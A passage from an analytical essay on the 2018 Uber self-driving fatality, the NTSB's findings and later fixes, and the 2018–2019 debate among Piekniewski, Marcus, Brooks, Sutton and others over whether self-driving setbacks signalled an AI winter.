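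The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its safety drivers weakly and failing to guard against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quoted the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the failures of the car and its driver "symptoms of a deeper problem".

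Investigators also found that Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, between September 2016 and March 2018. Piekniewski (2019), in *AI update, late 2019*, cited the number as further evidence that claims about self-driving cars were losing credibility. The number is much less damning than it sounds, because in 33 cases another vehicle hit Uber's car, 25 times from behind, and in two more a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary car. In the remaining two, Uber's car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and a safety driver who had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle steered into a parked car. The rear-end collisions might mean that Uber's cars braked when drivers behind did not expect it, but the published summary does not give their causes. The total also does not give a crash rate without the fleet's mileage.

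### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there on 26 March, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It was still confined to that loop when the NTSB finished its investigation eleven months later. Uber eventually sold its self-driving unit.

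Uber had meanwhile changed most of the features that investigators criticised. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and counted jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only soften an impact. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. A new camera system monitored the safety driver and sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a separate safety department. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that the company promised in August 2020 to publish more about the safety of its cars.

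The rules for other companies changed less. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. Companies that wanted a permit to test above 25 mph had to put a second person in the car or give a lone safety driver extra training. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one and used two people per car. Arizona had not changed its requirements by November 2019, so other companies could test there as Uber had. California expanded its rules in April 2018, weeks after the crash, to cover cars with no driver inside. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety report from every company testing on public roads. Such reports were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one.

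### Two readings of the crash

Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher who was forecasting an AI winter, gave the best-known sceptical reading of the crash in May 2018. In an essay republished by VentureBeat (2018), he called it "by far the biggest pin punching through the AI bubble". He had only the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018), which described the changing labels but did not mention that the software lost Herzberg's tracking history each time the label changed. The report also included the safety driver's statement that she had been monitoring the car's interface and that her phones were not in use. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB’s Preliminary Report* (2018) was more cautious, stating that the report "leaves many questions unanswered".

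Piekniewski found it striking that the car had spent seconds trying to identify the object ahead instead of making sure not to hit it. People, he argued, avoid an obstacle by reflex and work out what it was afterwards. Engineers train their systems on things that are easy to name and measure, and neglect the older skills of judging space, speed and movement. End-to-end learning would avoid the need for labels, but Piekniewski thought a network trained this way could easily learn patterns that match the right steering command only by accident, because a camera image contains a huge amount of information and a steering command very little. He concluded that the field needed "a different paradigm", and proposed systems that learn by predicting everything their sensors will detect next.

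The final report supports part of this. Uber's software depended too heavily on labels, and the lost tracking history made that dependence worse than Piekniewski could have known. But the software could plan a response without identifying Herzberg. It kept predicting her path, though incorrectly, and 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her even though it had labeled her "other".

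The repairs did not require a new paradigm either. Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber's engineers knew which case the software had to handle, so its success is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar situations, and sceptics worried about the long tail of those. Still, the result counts against treating this failure as a basic limit of deep learning.

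The NTSB assumed that experimental software would make mistakes, and investigated why Uber had so few safeguards to stop a mistake from killing someone. For that purpose, it was right to emphasize supervision and safety culture. Herzberg might have survived if the driver had been paying attention, a second person had been in the car, or the Volvo's automatic braking had been switched on.

The investigation's conclusion does not answer the sceptics, however, because a robotaxi has no safety driver. Uber's car detected a pedestrian on a lit, dry road more than five seconds before hitting her at 39 mph, so its system was plainly far from ready to drive alone. But the crash is poor evidence that the same was true of deep learning in cars generally, because Waymo also relied on neural networks for perception, and its vans were already driving in nearby Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat.

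## The 2018 argument that an AI winter had begun

Piekniewski (2018) argued in *AI winter is well on its way* that the AI boom was about to end, and that the Uber crash was the most dramatic of several signs. He published the essay on his blog on 28 May 2018, and by late October it had nearly 250,000 views.

He had made the same prediction eighteen months earlier in *AI and the ludic fallacy* (Piekniewski, 2016). The "ludic fallacy" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the mistake of treating real life as a game with known rules, and Piekniewski thought AI researchers were making it. They tested their programs on fixed datasets or on games such as Go, while robots still struggled with movements that a one-year-old can manage. A self-driving car is a robot on a public road, where almost anything can happen, and Piekniewski believed that programs that matched statistical patterns could deal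 only with what they had seen before. He therefore expected the self-driving car to "demolish the current AI hype". By self-driving he meant Level 5, because he thought nothing less could justify the money companies were spending.

### Tweets, image classifiers and test miles

The weakest evidence in the May essay concerns the mood of the field. Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive and one of deep learning's most enthusiastic promoters, averaged 0.802 tweets a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and only 0.263 in 2018 up to 24 May. Piekniewski suggested that Ng had gone quieter because other researchers were now challenging his claims. But Ng had also been quiet in 2015, in the middle of the boom, when he averaged 0.320 tweets a day. The 2018 figure is based on about 38 tweets.

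Piekniewski also noted that Yann LeCun had stepped down as Facebook's head of AI research to become its chief AI scientist, and that well-known researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France. He took this to mean the researchers were securing government grants because corporate interest was fading. He conceded that these were early signs, "just the body language".

His technical argument was that deep learning did not scale, meaning that larger models trained with more computing power were not getting correspondingly better. He based it on OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published twelve days earlier, which found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Among the image classifiers on its chart, the successors to AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, used far more computing, but in Piekniewski's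 view they had stopped improving much after the first tenfold increase. The estimates in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* imply that a later Google network, Xception, took roughly 900 times as much computing to train as AlexNet. Piekniewski thought Xception was only slightly better than the network it was based on.

The chart alone could not support his conclusion, because it plotted computing, not accuracy. According to the same study, more computing "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many areas. Piekniewski also thought that AlexNet had essentially solved ImageNet, and if so, later networks had little room to improve on that test, however capable they were. He added an important condition, that extra computing would not help much without at least ten times more data, which he thought only simulated games could supply. Language models trained on text from the web soon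 proved him wrong about games being the only source.

On self-driving cars, he cited California's disengagement reports and correctly pointed out that Nvidia's test cars could not go ten miles without a disengagement. Consumer Watchdog (2018), a campaign group that thought the cars unsafe without a human driver, published the totals for 2017. Some of them appear below, with the miles per disengagement calculated from them.

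| Company | Test cars | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 75 | 352,544 | 63 | 5,596 |
| GM Cruise | 86 | 131,675 | 105 | 1,254 |
| Nissan | 5 | 5,007 | 24 | 209 |
| Baidu | 4 | 1,971 | 48 | 41 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 505 | 105 | 4.8 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 3 | 1,087 | 842 | 1.3 |

Piekniewski chose Nvidia because it had promoted end-to-end learning most heavily, and he doubted that anyone still believed in that method. But the totals don't show what software Nvidia's two cars were running, and 505 miles is a very small sample. Companies also counted disengagements differently. CleanTechnica's *Annual Autonomous Car Disengagement Report Shows Waymo & GM Leading The Pack* (2018) reported that Nvidia included those at the start or end of a test run, while Nissan left them out. Even so, differences in counting probably don't explain the more than thousandfold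 gap between Nvidia and Waymo. The table is better evidence that companies were at very different stages than that the whole industry was stuck.

The reports also contain nothing about two of the companies he criticised most. Tesla declared no autonomous test miles in California in 2017. Uber did not have to file because it had received its permit only that May, according to The Drive's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Are the Most Competent, CA Reports Say*.

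Piekniewski judged Tesla by what its cars could do and what Musk said. In May 2018, according to Piekniewski, a Tesla on Autopilot still could not stop at a junction, recognise a traffic light or get round a roundabout. The drive across the United States that Musk had promised for the end of 2017 had not happened. On a conference call in February, Musk said that Tesla could have done it, but only with so much specialised code that the car would have managed that one route and no other. He also said that neural networks improve exponentially, so a car seems a poor driver for a long time and then suddenly a very good one. Piekniewski saw no such curve in the disengagement figures. Musk's admission about the specialised code is some of the best evidence in the essay, since he had good reason to present Tesla's progress favourably, but it concerns only one company, which was trying to do without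 lidar.

### Was progress stalling?

In February, before the crash, Piekniewski (2018) compared several years of figures in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update* and wrote that progress "appears to be plateauing", though he admitted that the trend was weak and rested on one or two data points. Waymo, which he called the unquestionable leader, had improved by only 9 per cent, from 5,127 miles per disengagement in 2016 to 5,596 in 2017.

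He attributed the plateau to the long tail of unusual driving situations. He thought better sensors and mapping had dealt with ordinary driving, and that the remaining disengagements came from situations that required common sense or anticipating what other people would do. Handling those would need better AI. He also estimated that disengagements were about a hundred times more frequent than crashes by human drivers. If one in ten of Waymo's disengagements would otherwise have ended in a crash, its cars were still ten times worse than human drivers. The one in ten was a guess, as he more or less acknowledged, because nobody knew how many disengagements prevented a crash.

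The plateau ended in 2018, when Waymo (2019) reported 11,017 miles per disengagement, almost twice the figure for the year before. Piekniewski could not have known this in May, but it shows that one flat year was weak evidence. It does not refute his explanation, because a company can halve its disengagement rate and still have very many rare situations left to handle.

### The June addendum and the October update

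Readers objected that AI was plainly not in decline. Piekniewski answered in a June addendum that they had misunderstood him. He wrote that hype is a lagging indicator, so it stays high until well after the underlying business has started to fail. He compared AI to a stock market, where people who own overpriced shares keep praising them while looking for buyers. He predicted that investors would likewise keep promoting AI while quietly selling out, and that the winter would become official only when nobody was left to buy.

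This is a plausible account of how bubbles burst, but it made his evidence one-sided. In May he had counted fewer tweets and less praise for deep learning as signs of a coming winter, but after June he no longer counted a sold-out conference as a sign against one.

Other readers pointed out that AI was already making money, unlike in earlier booms. Piekniewski accepted that image search and speech recognition worked, but thought such applications were nearly three years old and that little had followed them. He had gone to a session on applications at a large machine-learning conference in Sydney and found it "superbly underwhelming". He also argued that current income mattered less than the returns investors expected. He called autonomous vehicles "the focal point of that investment" and thought they were the application least likely to succeed.

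He also discussed Waymo, which the May essay had left out. Its driverless vans near Phoenix ran in a quiet area with a 25 mph speed limit and good phone reception, so staff could watch them remotely. He wrote that even if Waymo put a million such vans on the road, it would prove nothing about autonomy, because the service would run at a huge loss. He was right that a small, easy area is a weak test, but he offered no evidence that people were controlling the vans remotely. His objection about losses also changed the question from whether a car could drive itself to whether it could do so profitably. He expected Google to fund Waymo for perhaps another ten years, unless one of its cars killed somebody. With that funding, the leading project could survive for a long time without making a profit, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse.

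By late October, when Piekniewski (2018) reviewed his forecast in *AI winter*, there was more bad news about self-driving cars. Tesla had said in August that the cross-country drive was no longer a priority, and on 18 October it removed the full self-driving option from its order pages because customers found it confusing. Journalists reported that Waymo's cars had trouble with left turns and merging onto freeways. Uber had practically ended its work on self-driving trucks. One GM source had told Reuters that "nothing is on schedule", and people at GM and Cruise had said that Cruise's cars sometimes could not tell whether an object was moving and that a large launch in 2019 looked highly unlikely.

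These reports are much stronger evidence than the tweet counts, and the Cruise report points to problems with perception, where the companies used deep learning most. Piekniewski's wider evidence was more mixed. He cited the closure of Brooks's industrial robot company Rethink Robotics and a defeat for OpenAI's program at the video game Dota 2. He also wrote that AI had not yet solved *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that was very hard for programs because it gives few rewards to learn from. On 1 November he added a note that OpenAI had solved it.

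### The argument in five premises

Piekniewski never set out his argument step by step. Put together from these posts, it has five premises:

1. Driving is the largest bet that investors have made on AI.
2. Progress in driving is stalling.
3. It is stalling because of a limit of deep learning, and not for reasons peculiar to cars.
4. When driving disappoints them, investors will draw the general lesson and lose faith in AI as a whole.
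5. No other application will make up for the loss.

If all five premises are true, a winter is likely, but the evidence he gave for them was very uneven. He gave no figures to show that driving was the largest bet, although that premise made cars matter more than any other product. He said the most about the stalling, citing disengagement figures and missed dates.

He based his claim about deep learning mainly on laboratory studies of image classifiers. In one, researchers collected new test pictures that closely resembled a standard set, and all the classifiers they tested were substantially less accurate on the new pictures. In another, changing a single pixel was enough to make a network misclassify an image. These results show that the networks were fragile, and they justify caution about a car that depends on them. But a car sees a pedestrian in many successive images, and often with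 lidar and radar as well, so an error rate on single pictures does not directly apply to the road.

The premise about investors has the least support. Piekniewski wrote in 2016 that in a winter everyone in AI gets "equally busted", including critics like himself. In June 2018 he predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. He did not explain why investors who lost money on robotaxis would stop funding speech recognition. The first AI winter only partly supports the premise, because the failure of machine translation was not the only cause of the wider cuts.

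Piekniewski could have been right that funding would fall even if he was wrong about the limits of deep learning, because investors can panic over a technology that works, or abandon a sound product when a cheaper one appears, as they did with Lisp machines. He could also have been right that deep learning was the wrong way to build a self-driving car without a winter following, if investors judged its other uses separately.

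### Marcus on familiar and unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, gave the most careful explanation of why deep learning might fail at driving. He had founded a machine-learning start-up that Uber bought, and had criticised deep learning since 2012. His paper *Deep Learning*, published in January 2018, lists ten weaknesses of the method. He traced most of them to the difference between interpolation, where a new case lies among the examples a system has trained on, and extrapolation, where it lies outside them.

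He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997. He trained small neural networks to do something trivial, which was to give back whatever number they received:

f(x) = x

He trained the networks only on even numbers, written in binary. They then handled even numbers they had not seen before, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network answered 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the network had never had an example in which the last digit should be 1. A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the number, but the network had learned something else that also fit all its training examples.

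These networks were tiny, with three layers, and adding more layers did not help. Marcus acknowledged that convolutional networks solve one problem of this kind, recognising an object in a new position, but he thought there was still no general solution. The experiment illustrates the idea clearly, but it does not show how often a car meets a situation that differs from its training data as the odd numbers did.

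Marcus had also warned about accuracy. MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI’s Limitations* (2017) reports that he told a seminar in November 2017 that a system that is right 80 per cent of the time may be good enough for advertising but not for an autonomous car. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published by Packt, he doubted that more data alone would make a car accurate enough for Manhattan, and said that even 99.99 per cent would be much worse than a human driver. He did not say what the percentage would measure. If a car made one decision every second, 99.99 per cent would mean a mistake about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but the harmful ones would add up across a city's many cars.

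Marcus's forecast was milder than Piekniewski's. He wrote that AI "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding" if driverless cars proved unsafe or failed to reach full autonomy after so many promises. He also wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several, and to combine it with programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Self-driving systems in 2018 already combined learned perception with hand-written planning, so they were closer to what Marcus recommended than his criticism might suggest, but they were still having trouble.

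### The Verge and the comparison with chatbots

Marcus's distinction reached a larger audience through Russell Brandom's article *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock*, which The Verge published on 3 July 2018 and Engadget featured in *Recommended Reading*. Brandom asked whether driving was a problem of interpolation or of generalization, meaning the ability to cope with something really new. An image search trained on thousands of pictures of ocelots can recognise one, but it cannot work out what an ocelot looks like from pictures of house cats and jaguars, even though ocelots are somewhere in between. If driving mostly consists of familiar objects and fixed rules, more data should eventually be enough. If it keeps producing new situations, a car will meet many of them unprepared, and accidents may not become rarer.

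Marcus did not claim to know which was true. He told Brandom that driverless cars were "like a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer". Brandom leaned towards the gloomier view and listed three crashes, each with its own odd circumstances: the Uber crash, a Tesla that drove into a white lorry in 2016, and another Tesla that steered towards a barrier and sped up. A blogger who read the article gave a milder example. In *Autonomous cars and robots beating clothes on rocks* (2018), a father teaching his daughter to drive tells her to slow down near some shops. As she asks why, she passes a man in a mouth-propelled wheelchair going the wrong way beside the parked cars. The father could use that one encounter to teach her a general rule, whereas a neural network of 2018 would normally have needed many examples.

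Brandom's other evidence was weaker. He repeated the sceptics' view that disengagement figures were reaching a plateau. He also cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. He noted that the first death linked to Tesla's Autopilot came after about 130 million miles. Autopilot had therefore not met RAND's standard, but one death is not enough to show that it was more dangerous than a human driver. Autopilot was also a Level 2 system, so it was not driving alone.

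Marcus compared self-driving cars to chatbots. He told Brandom that companies had promised useful chatbots in 2015, but that these had turned out badly because conversation was "not just a matter of collecting data". Most companies gave up on them after the excitement faded. In his paper, Marcus gave the example of M, an assistant that Facebook launched with much publicity in 2015 and later reduced to a few small tasks such as calendar entries.

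The comparison with chatbots was meant to support the claim about deep learning, but it counts against the claim about investors. Chatbots were the most recent disappointment the sceptics could point to. They had been heavily promoted and had failed for what Marcus considered a general reason, yet funding for AI had continued. The failure of self-driving cars might have had a larger effect, because they were a much more expensive project.

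Brooks, who had been sceptical about the dates for years, read the article and largely agreed with it. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he was annoyed by Ng's suggestion that the government should ask people to be "lawful and considerate" around the cars, so that the software would not have to cope with someone on a pogo stick in the middle of a highway. Brooks objected that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets, and now pedestrians would have to adapt to the cars. He expected cities and habits to change gradually over decades, and did not predict that funding for AI would collapse.

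### Popular Science and the speed of improvement

In August, Popular Science linked the missed dates for self-driving cars directly to the fear of an AI winter. It cited Piekniewski's view that deep learning had slowed, and a calculation by Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Moore said companies would have to cut interventions by safety drivers by more than 60 per cent every year for driverless cars to launch in the early 2020s with 99.9999 per cent safety. He did not believe they were progressing nearly that fast. The article put the actual reductions at 20 per cent in some years and less than 10 per cent in others.

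Small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal because they compound. If interventions fall by a fraction r each year, the share left after n years is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If interventions fall by 60 per cent a year, they reach a tenth of their starting level in about two and a half years. At 20 per cent this takes just over ten years, and at 5 per cent about 45. Moore's argument was therefore a better reason to doubt the companies' dates than any single crash. But it holds only if the rate stays the same. Waymo's disengagement rate in California fell by about 8 per cent in 2017 and by about 49 per cent in 2018. A tenfold improvement would take almost three decades at the 2017 rate of decline, but between three and four years at the 2018 rate.

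François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the deep learning software library Keras, claimed more broadly that progress in deep learning was slowing. In December 2017 he said that deep learning had reached "diminishing returns" on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech, a remark Marcus quoted at the start of his paper. In a later tweet, which Piekniewski quoted in October 2018, Chollet wrote that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, yet progress was the slowest in five years, and concluded that it was "time for something new".

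Chollet knew the field well and had no obvious reason to disparage it, so his opinion was worth taking seriously, but it was an impression rather than a measurement. The five years he was comparing began soon after the ImageNet result, when progress was unusually fast, so even the slowest of them could have been fast by earlier standards. His 2017 remark also covered only problems where deep learning had already succeeded, so it didn't rule out progress on others.

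### Three claims under one name

The critics were often quoted together, but their forecasts differed. Some of their claims were about driving, others about what deep learning could do, and others about money.

| Who | Driving | Deep learning | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski | Full autonomy needs new discoveries | The wrong approach; larger models help little | A winter is coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later" |
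| Marcus | May contain too many surprises for current methods | Weak outside its training examples; needs other methods beside it | A sharp fall is possible if cars disappoint |
| Brandom, The Verge | Reliable cars may be years or decades away | May be unable to generalize well enough | Self-driving companies could suffer badly |
| Popular Science | The companies' dates look wrong | Has slowed, according to critics | A winter is possible but hard to predict |
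| Chollet | – | Slowest progress in five years | – |
| Brooks | Will arrive gradually, over decades | Has unsolved problems that matter for driving | – |

Only Piekniewski firmly predicted a winter in the sense of a collapse in funding and interest. Brandom used "AI winter" to mean a painful correction in expectations, which could happen without a fall in investment. The critics agreed most about driving, where their evidence was strongest. Readers, especially of short news articles, could easily mistake agreement that robotaxis would be late for agreement that AI was in trouble.

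### No date and no measure

Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time. He also wrote that he had no idea how deep the winter would be. Such a forecast is very hard to get wrong, since nearly every boom ends eventually. His title made a stronger claim, because a winter "well on its way" in May 2018 should have been visible within a few years. In October he thought the bubble would take "a while" to deflate.

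He did not say how far funding would have to fall, or whether he meant research grants, venture capital or the budgets of large companies. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a later essay, defined a winter more precisely, as a fall of at least 50 per cent in annual global investment in AI, which anyone could check against investment figures. It gave such a fall a 5 per cent chance of happening by 2030.

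Piekniewski came closest to offering a measure in his June addendum, where he claimed that each death would halve the number of willing investors. Taken literally, this means only one in eight would remain after three deaths, though he probably did not intend it as a formula. His account of how bubbles end is easier to test because it gives an order of events: the earliest investors withdraw first, then start-ups run out of money, and publicity fades last. If he was right, seed funding for new AI companies should have started to fall while the conferences were still selling out.

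## What opponents of the winter forecast answered at the time

Piekniewski's essay set off heated arguments on Hacker News and Reddit, and people were still answering the winter forecast in 2020. Most of those who replied argued that AI could survive a failure in driving, or that its methods were better than the sceptics believed, rather than defending the carmakers' dates. They also meant different things by a winter. In a discussion among researchers published by AIhub (2020), Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt offered three meanings: cooler expectations, less funding, or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University thought people usually meant less funding.

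### Income that did not depend on cars

Many opponents thought AI would stay funded because it already made money. *AI Winter Sets In*, published in 2019 in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, argued that significant revenue would sustain investment, and that research relied less than ever on governments and institutions. Michael Littman of Brown University told AIhub that he had become a little less worried, because wide use "protects against the worst possible outcomes".

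Piekniewski had answered in June 2018 that investors cared about future returns and expected most of them to come from autonomous cars. He was right that a profitable industry can still disappoint people who paid too much for it. But neither side knew how much of the money depended on cars. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that technology companies had spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, and other companies $26 billion to $39 billion, but those totals do not separate driving from other uses.

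Income from one product also does not protect every project. The Batch's article noted that DeepMind, Alphabet's deep learning subsidiary, had cost its parent $570 million as of 2018, and conceded that problems such as those in autonomous driving "could become indictments of the entire field". Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University passed on a similar worry from a colleague in industry. Google's engineers had worked on speech for 20 years when deep learning arrived, so they could add it to software they already had. Managers then asked for self-driving cars, but their teams had neither the experience nor the software for them. The colleague feared that corporate funding would run out before those teams succeeded. On this account, delays in self-driving cars are weak evidence about the limits of deep learning, but they could still frighten the people funding it.

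### Whether working technology prevents a winter

Brendan Dixon, a software architect who had built an expert system at IBM in the 1980s, argued in *AI Winter Is Coming* (Mind Matters, 2018) that, despite the title, winter was not coming. He wrote that earlier winters had one straightforward cause: "The technology did not work." Translation programs failed to translate, and expert systems were not experts. Some of the new systems did work on real problems, and Dixon expected people to keep paying for them. He still accepted much of the sceptics' case about deep learning, including that the field was nearing the limits of what more data and computing could do.

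His history is too simple, because Lisp machines worked and still lost their market. In a forum debate about Piekniewski's essay, a commenter who had lived through the end of the last winter recalled that researchers and companies kept using the earlier techniques after the publicity had gone. If so, useful technology can survive a winter but does not necessarily prevent one. The commenter expected deep learning to go through a similar quiet period, while narrow applications changed industries such as manufacturing and agriculture. Jeff Bigham of Carnegie Mellon University described much the same prospect more cheerfully in The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019), forecasting a "rich harvest" of useful applications as the hype deflated.

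In the forum thread *Your views on "A.I winter" warnings appearing online* (2019), a developer who had worked on driver assistance for a German car-parts supplier gave direct evidence that deep learning worked in cars. A team there had spent years hand-designing the visual features its software detected. Within a few months, the developer built a much simpler convolutional network that performed far better. The post gives no figures, and driver assistance is easier than fully autonomous driving. Still, it compares deep learning with hand-designed features on the same task, and a missed robotaxi deadline provides no such comparison. Suppliers could also sell such a system without waiting for robotaxis.

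### Schuchmann on the known limits

The Batch's article also said that technical leaders knew the shortcomings of deep learning and that researchers were working to overcome them. This is weak reassurance by itself, since researchers can know about a problem for decades without solving it. Sebastian Schuchmann was more specific in "Probability of an Approaching AI Winter", an August 2019 article reprinted in Salem Press' *Seasons of AI*. He took three causes of the earlier winters (inflated promises, funding cuts and technical limits) and examined whether each was present in 2019.

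Schuchmann agreed with the sceptics that expectations were too high, and he thought the fast-growing attendance at AI conferences fitted the pattern that had preceded the fall in the 1980s. But he considered funding much safer, because large companies were building AI into their products and the United States, China and the European Union had all announced ambitious plans. He expected rivalry between states to make government cuts unlikely for some years. He also noted that cuts take years to be felt because existing research programmes continue, so new commitments are a better guide than current research activity. Piekniewski's one example of a cut was Ontario's reported reduction in AI spending, which he called "the first serious frostbite of the incoming winter" in *AI circus, mid 2019 update*. But Ontario is one province, and DARPA alone had announced a $2 billion programme in September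 2018.

Schuchmann's discussion of technical limits is the most useful part. A program trained to play the Atari game Breakout did very badly when researchers slightly changed the height of the paddle. OpenAI had since built a benchmark to measure such failures, and had kept training its Dota 2 program through substantial changes to the game's rules. Another limit was the cost of labelling data, which Schuchmann hoped self-supervised learning would address. In this method, a model predicts a missing part of its data, such as the next frame of a video or the next word of a text. The data contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. He cited GPT-2, OpenAI's new text generator, as a promising result.

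These examples show that researchers were working on the weaknesses Marcus and Piekniewski described, but in games, images and text rather than driving. Schuchmann also conceded that deep learning dominated AI much as expert systems had in the 1980s, so a similar technical failure could have similar results. Despite the title of his article, he concluded that "no certain statements or predictions can be made".

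### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, made a much more general case for methods that use more computing. He looked back over 70 years of AI and found that several times, researchers had built their own knowledge of a problem into programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use far more computing overtook those programs. Sutton did not mention cars or AI winters.

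In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. Sutton argued that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. Adding human knowledge improves a program faster over a few years, but it also tends to complicate the program, which makes extra computing harder to use later.

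If the pattern Sutton described holds for driving, learned planners should eventually outperform hand-written ones like Baidu's. His argument also counts against Marcus's wish to combine deep learning with explicit rules, and against Piekniewski's claim that deep learning did not scale. However, it does not support the carmakers' dates. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a company with a 2021 deadline might have been right to write rules by hand.

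The examples also make the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and lose without hurting anyone, but a car cannot practise that way on a street. Progress also required more than computing power. Piekniewski pointed out two months later that general-purpose neural networks had existed since the 1980s, yet the breakthrough on ImageNet required a carefully designed convolutional network and several training tricks. Sutton listed convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems still build in, so the two disagreed mainly about how much design would remain necessary.

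### Tesla's fleet and the rare cases

Tesla offered a more specific answer to the long tail at its Autonomy Day for investors on 22 April 2019, where Andrej Karpathy explained how the company meant to learn from its customers' cars. Users summarised his method in *Tesla Live Stream*, a Hacker News thread started by kiddz. First, Tesla sends the cars a trigger, a description of the situation it wants examples of, and they return matching recordings. Tesla then retrains its network on these recordings, using the drivers' actions as labels. Finally, it tests the new network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", without letting it drive, and uses the network's mistakes to decide what to collect next.

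In May, Piekniewski listed reasons why this might not be enough, in reply to a tweet by Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI:

- People avoid dangerous situations, so their recordings contain too few of them.
- Ordinary driving swamps the rare cases in training.
- Half a million cars may still miss much of the long tail, especially if it keeps changing.
- Self-driving cars will meet different rare cases from those that human drivers meet.
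- Tesla's network may be unable to represent what it needs to learn, even with all the data.
- The computer in the car may be too weak.

The second reason is easy to put into numbers. Training reduces the average error over all the examples. If a share p of them show rare situations, then:

average error = (1 − p) × ordinary error + p × rare error

Suppose that one training example in 100,000 is rare, and that the network's error is 0.01 in ordinary situations and 1 in rare ones. Getting every rare case right would then lower the average error by only about 0.1 per cent, so training would hardly correct them. Tesla's triggers are a way to increase the share of rare cases in the training data. If that share were a tenth, rare cases would account for about 92 per cent of the average error. Piekniewski's second objection is therefore strong against a company that trains on everything its cars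 record, but Karpathy had described a way to avoid the problem.

Triggers help less with the other problems. Engineers can request only situations they have thought of or that shadow mode has exposed. No recording of human driving shows how people will behave around a car with nobody in it. On computing power, Tesla claimed that its new chip was 21 times faster than any other. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) explained that this meant faster at running Tesla's own software. The comparison did not show that the chip was fast enough for a car without a driver. Piekniewski noted that competitors had lidar and more powerful computers but were not close to full autonomy either.

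### Waymo and the streets of Phoenix

Readers had also complained that Piekniewski left Waymo out. He answered in June 2018 that the company had chosen easy streets and would lose money on them. He was also unimpressed by its plan to buy up to 60,000 vans, since Uber had ordered 20,000 Volvos the year before. Such orders do only show what a company hopes for. In the Hacker News thread, a user added that Phoenix had almost ideal conditions, with little rain, plenty of daylight, wide and fairly new roads, and few pedestrians.

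All this was good reason to doubt that Waymo would soon be in Boston, but it was weak support for the claim that deep learning could not drive a car, because Waymo's driverless vans also relied on deep learning. In late 2019, Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter?* cited those vans as a sign that the industry was "close to a takeoff". This overstated the evidence, since nobody could tell from a few cars in one suburb how quickly a service would spread.

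### Ng, Brooks and the pogo stick

Ng, who was involved with the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, offered another answer to the problem of rare cases by suggesting that people should adapt to the cars. He told Brandom that many companies' cars could handle a pogo stick at a crossing. Brandom nevertheless summed up his position as "training bystanders to anticipate self-driving behavior".

Brooks wrote that he hoped Ng had said none of it, and addressed his reply to an imaginary "Professor Confused". He argued that if asking people to behave better worked, governments should do it at once and save the 35,000 people who died on American roads each year. Drunk driving was already illegal, and people still did it. He also pointed to driverless trains, whose operators use glass walls to keep passengers off the tracks. When readers named London's Docklands Light Railway and Vancouver's SkyTrain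 as counterexamples, he answered that London had an attendant on every train and Vancouver relied on station staff, transit police and cameras.

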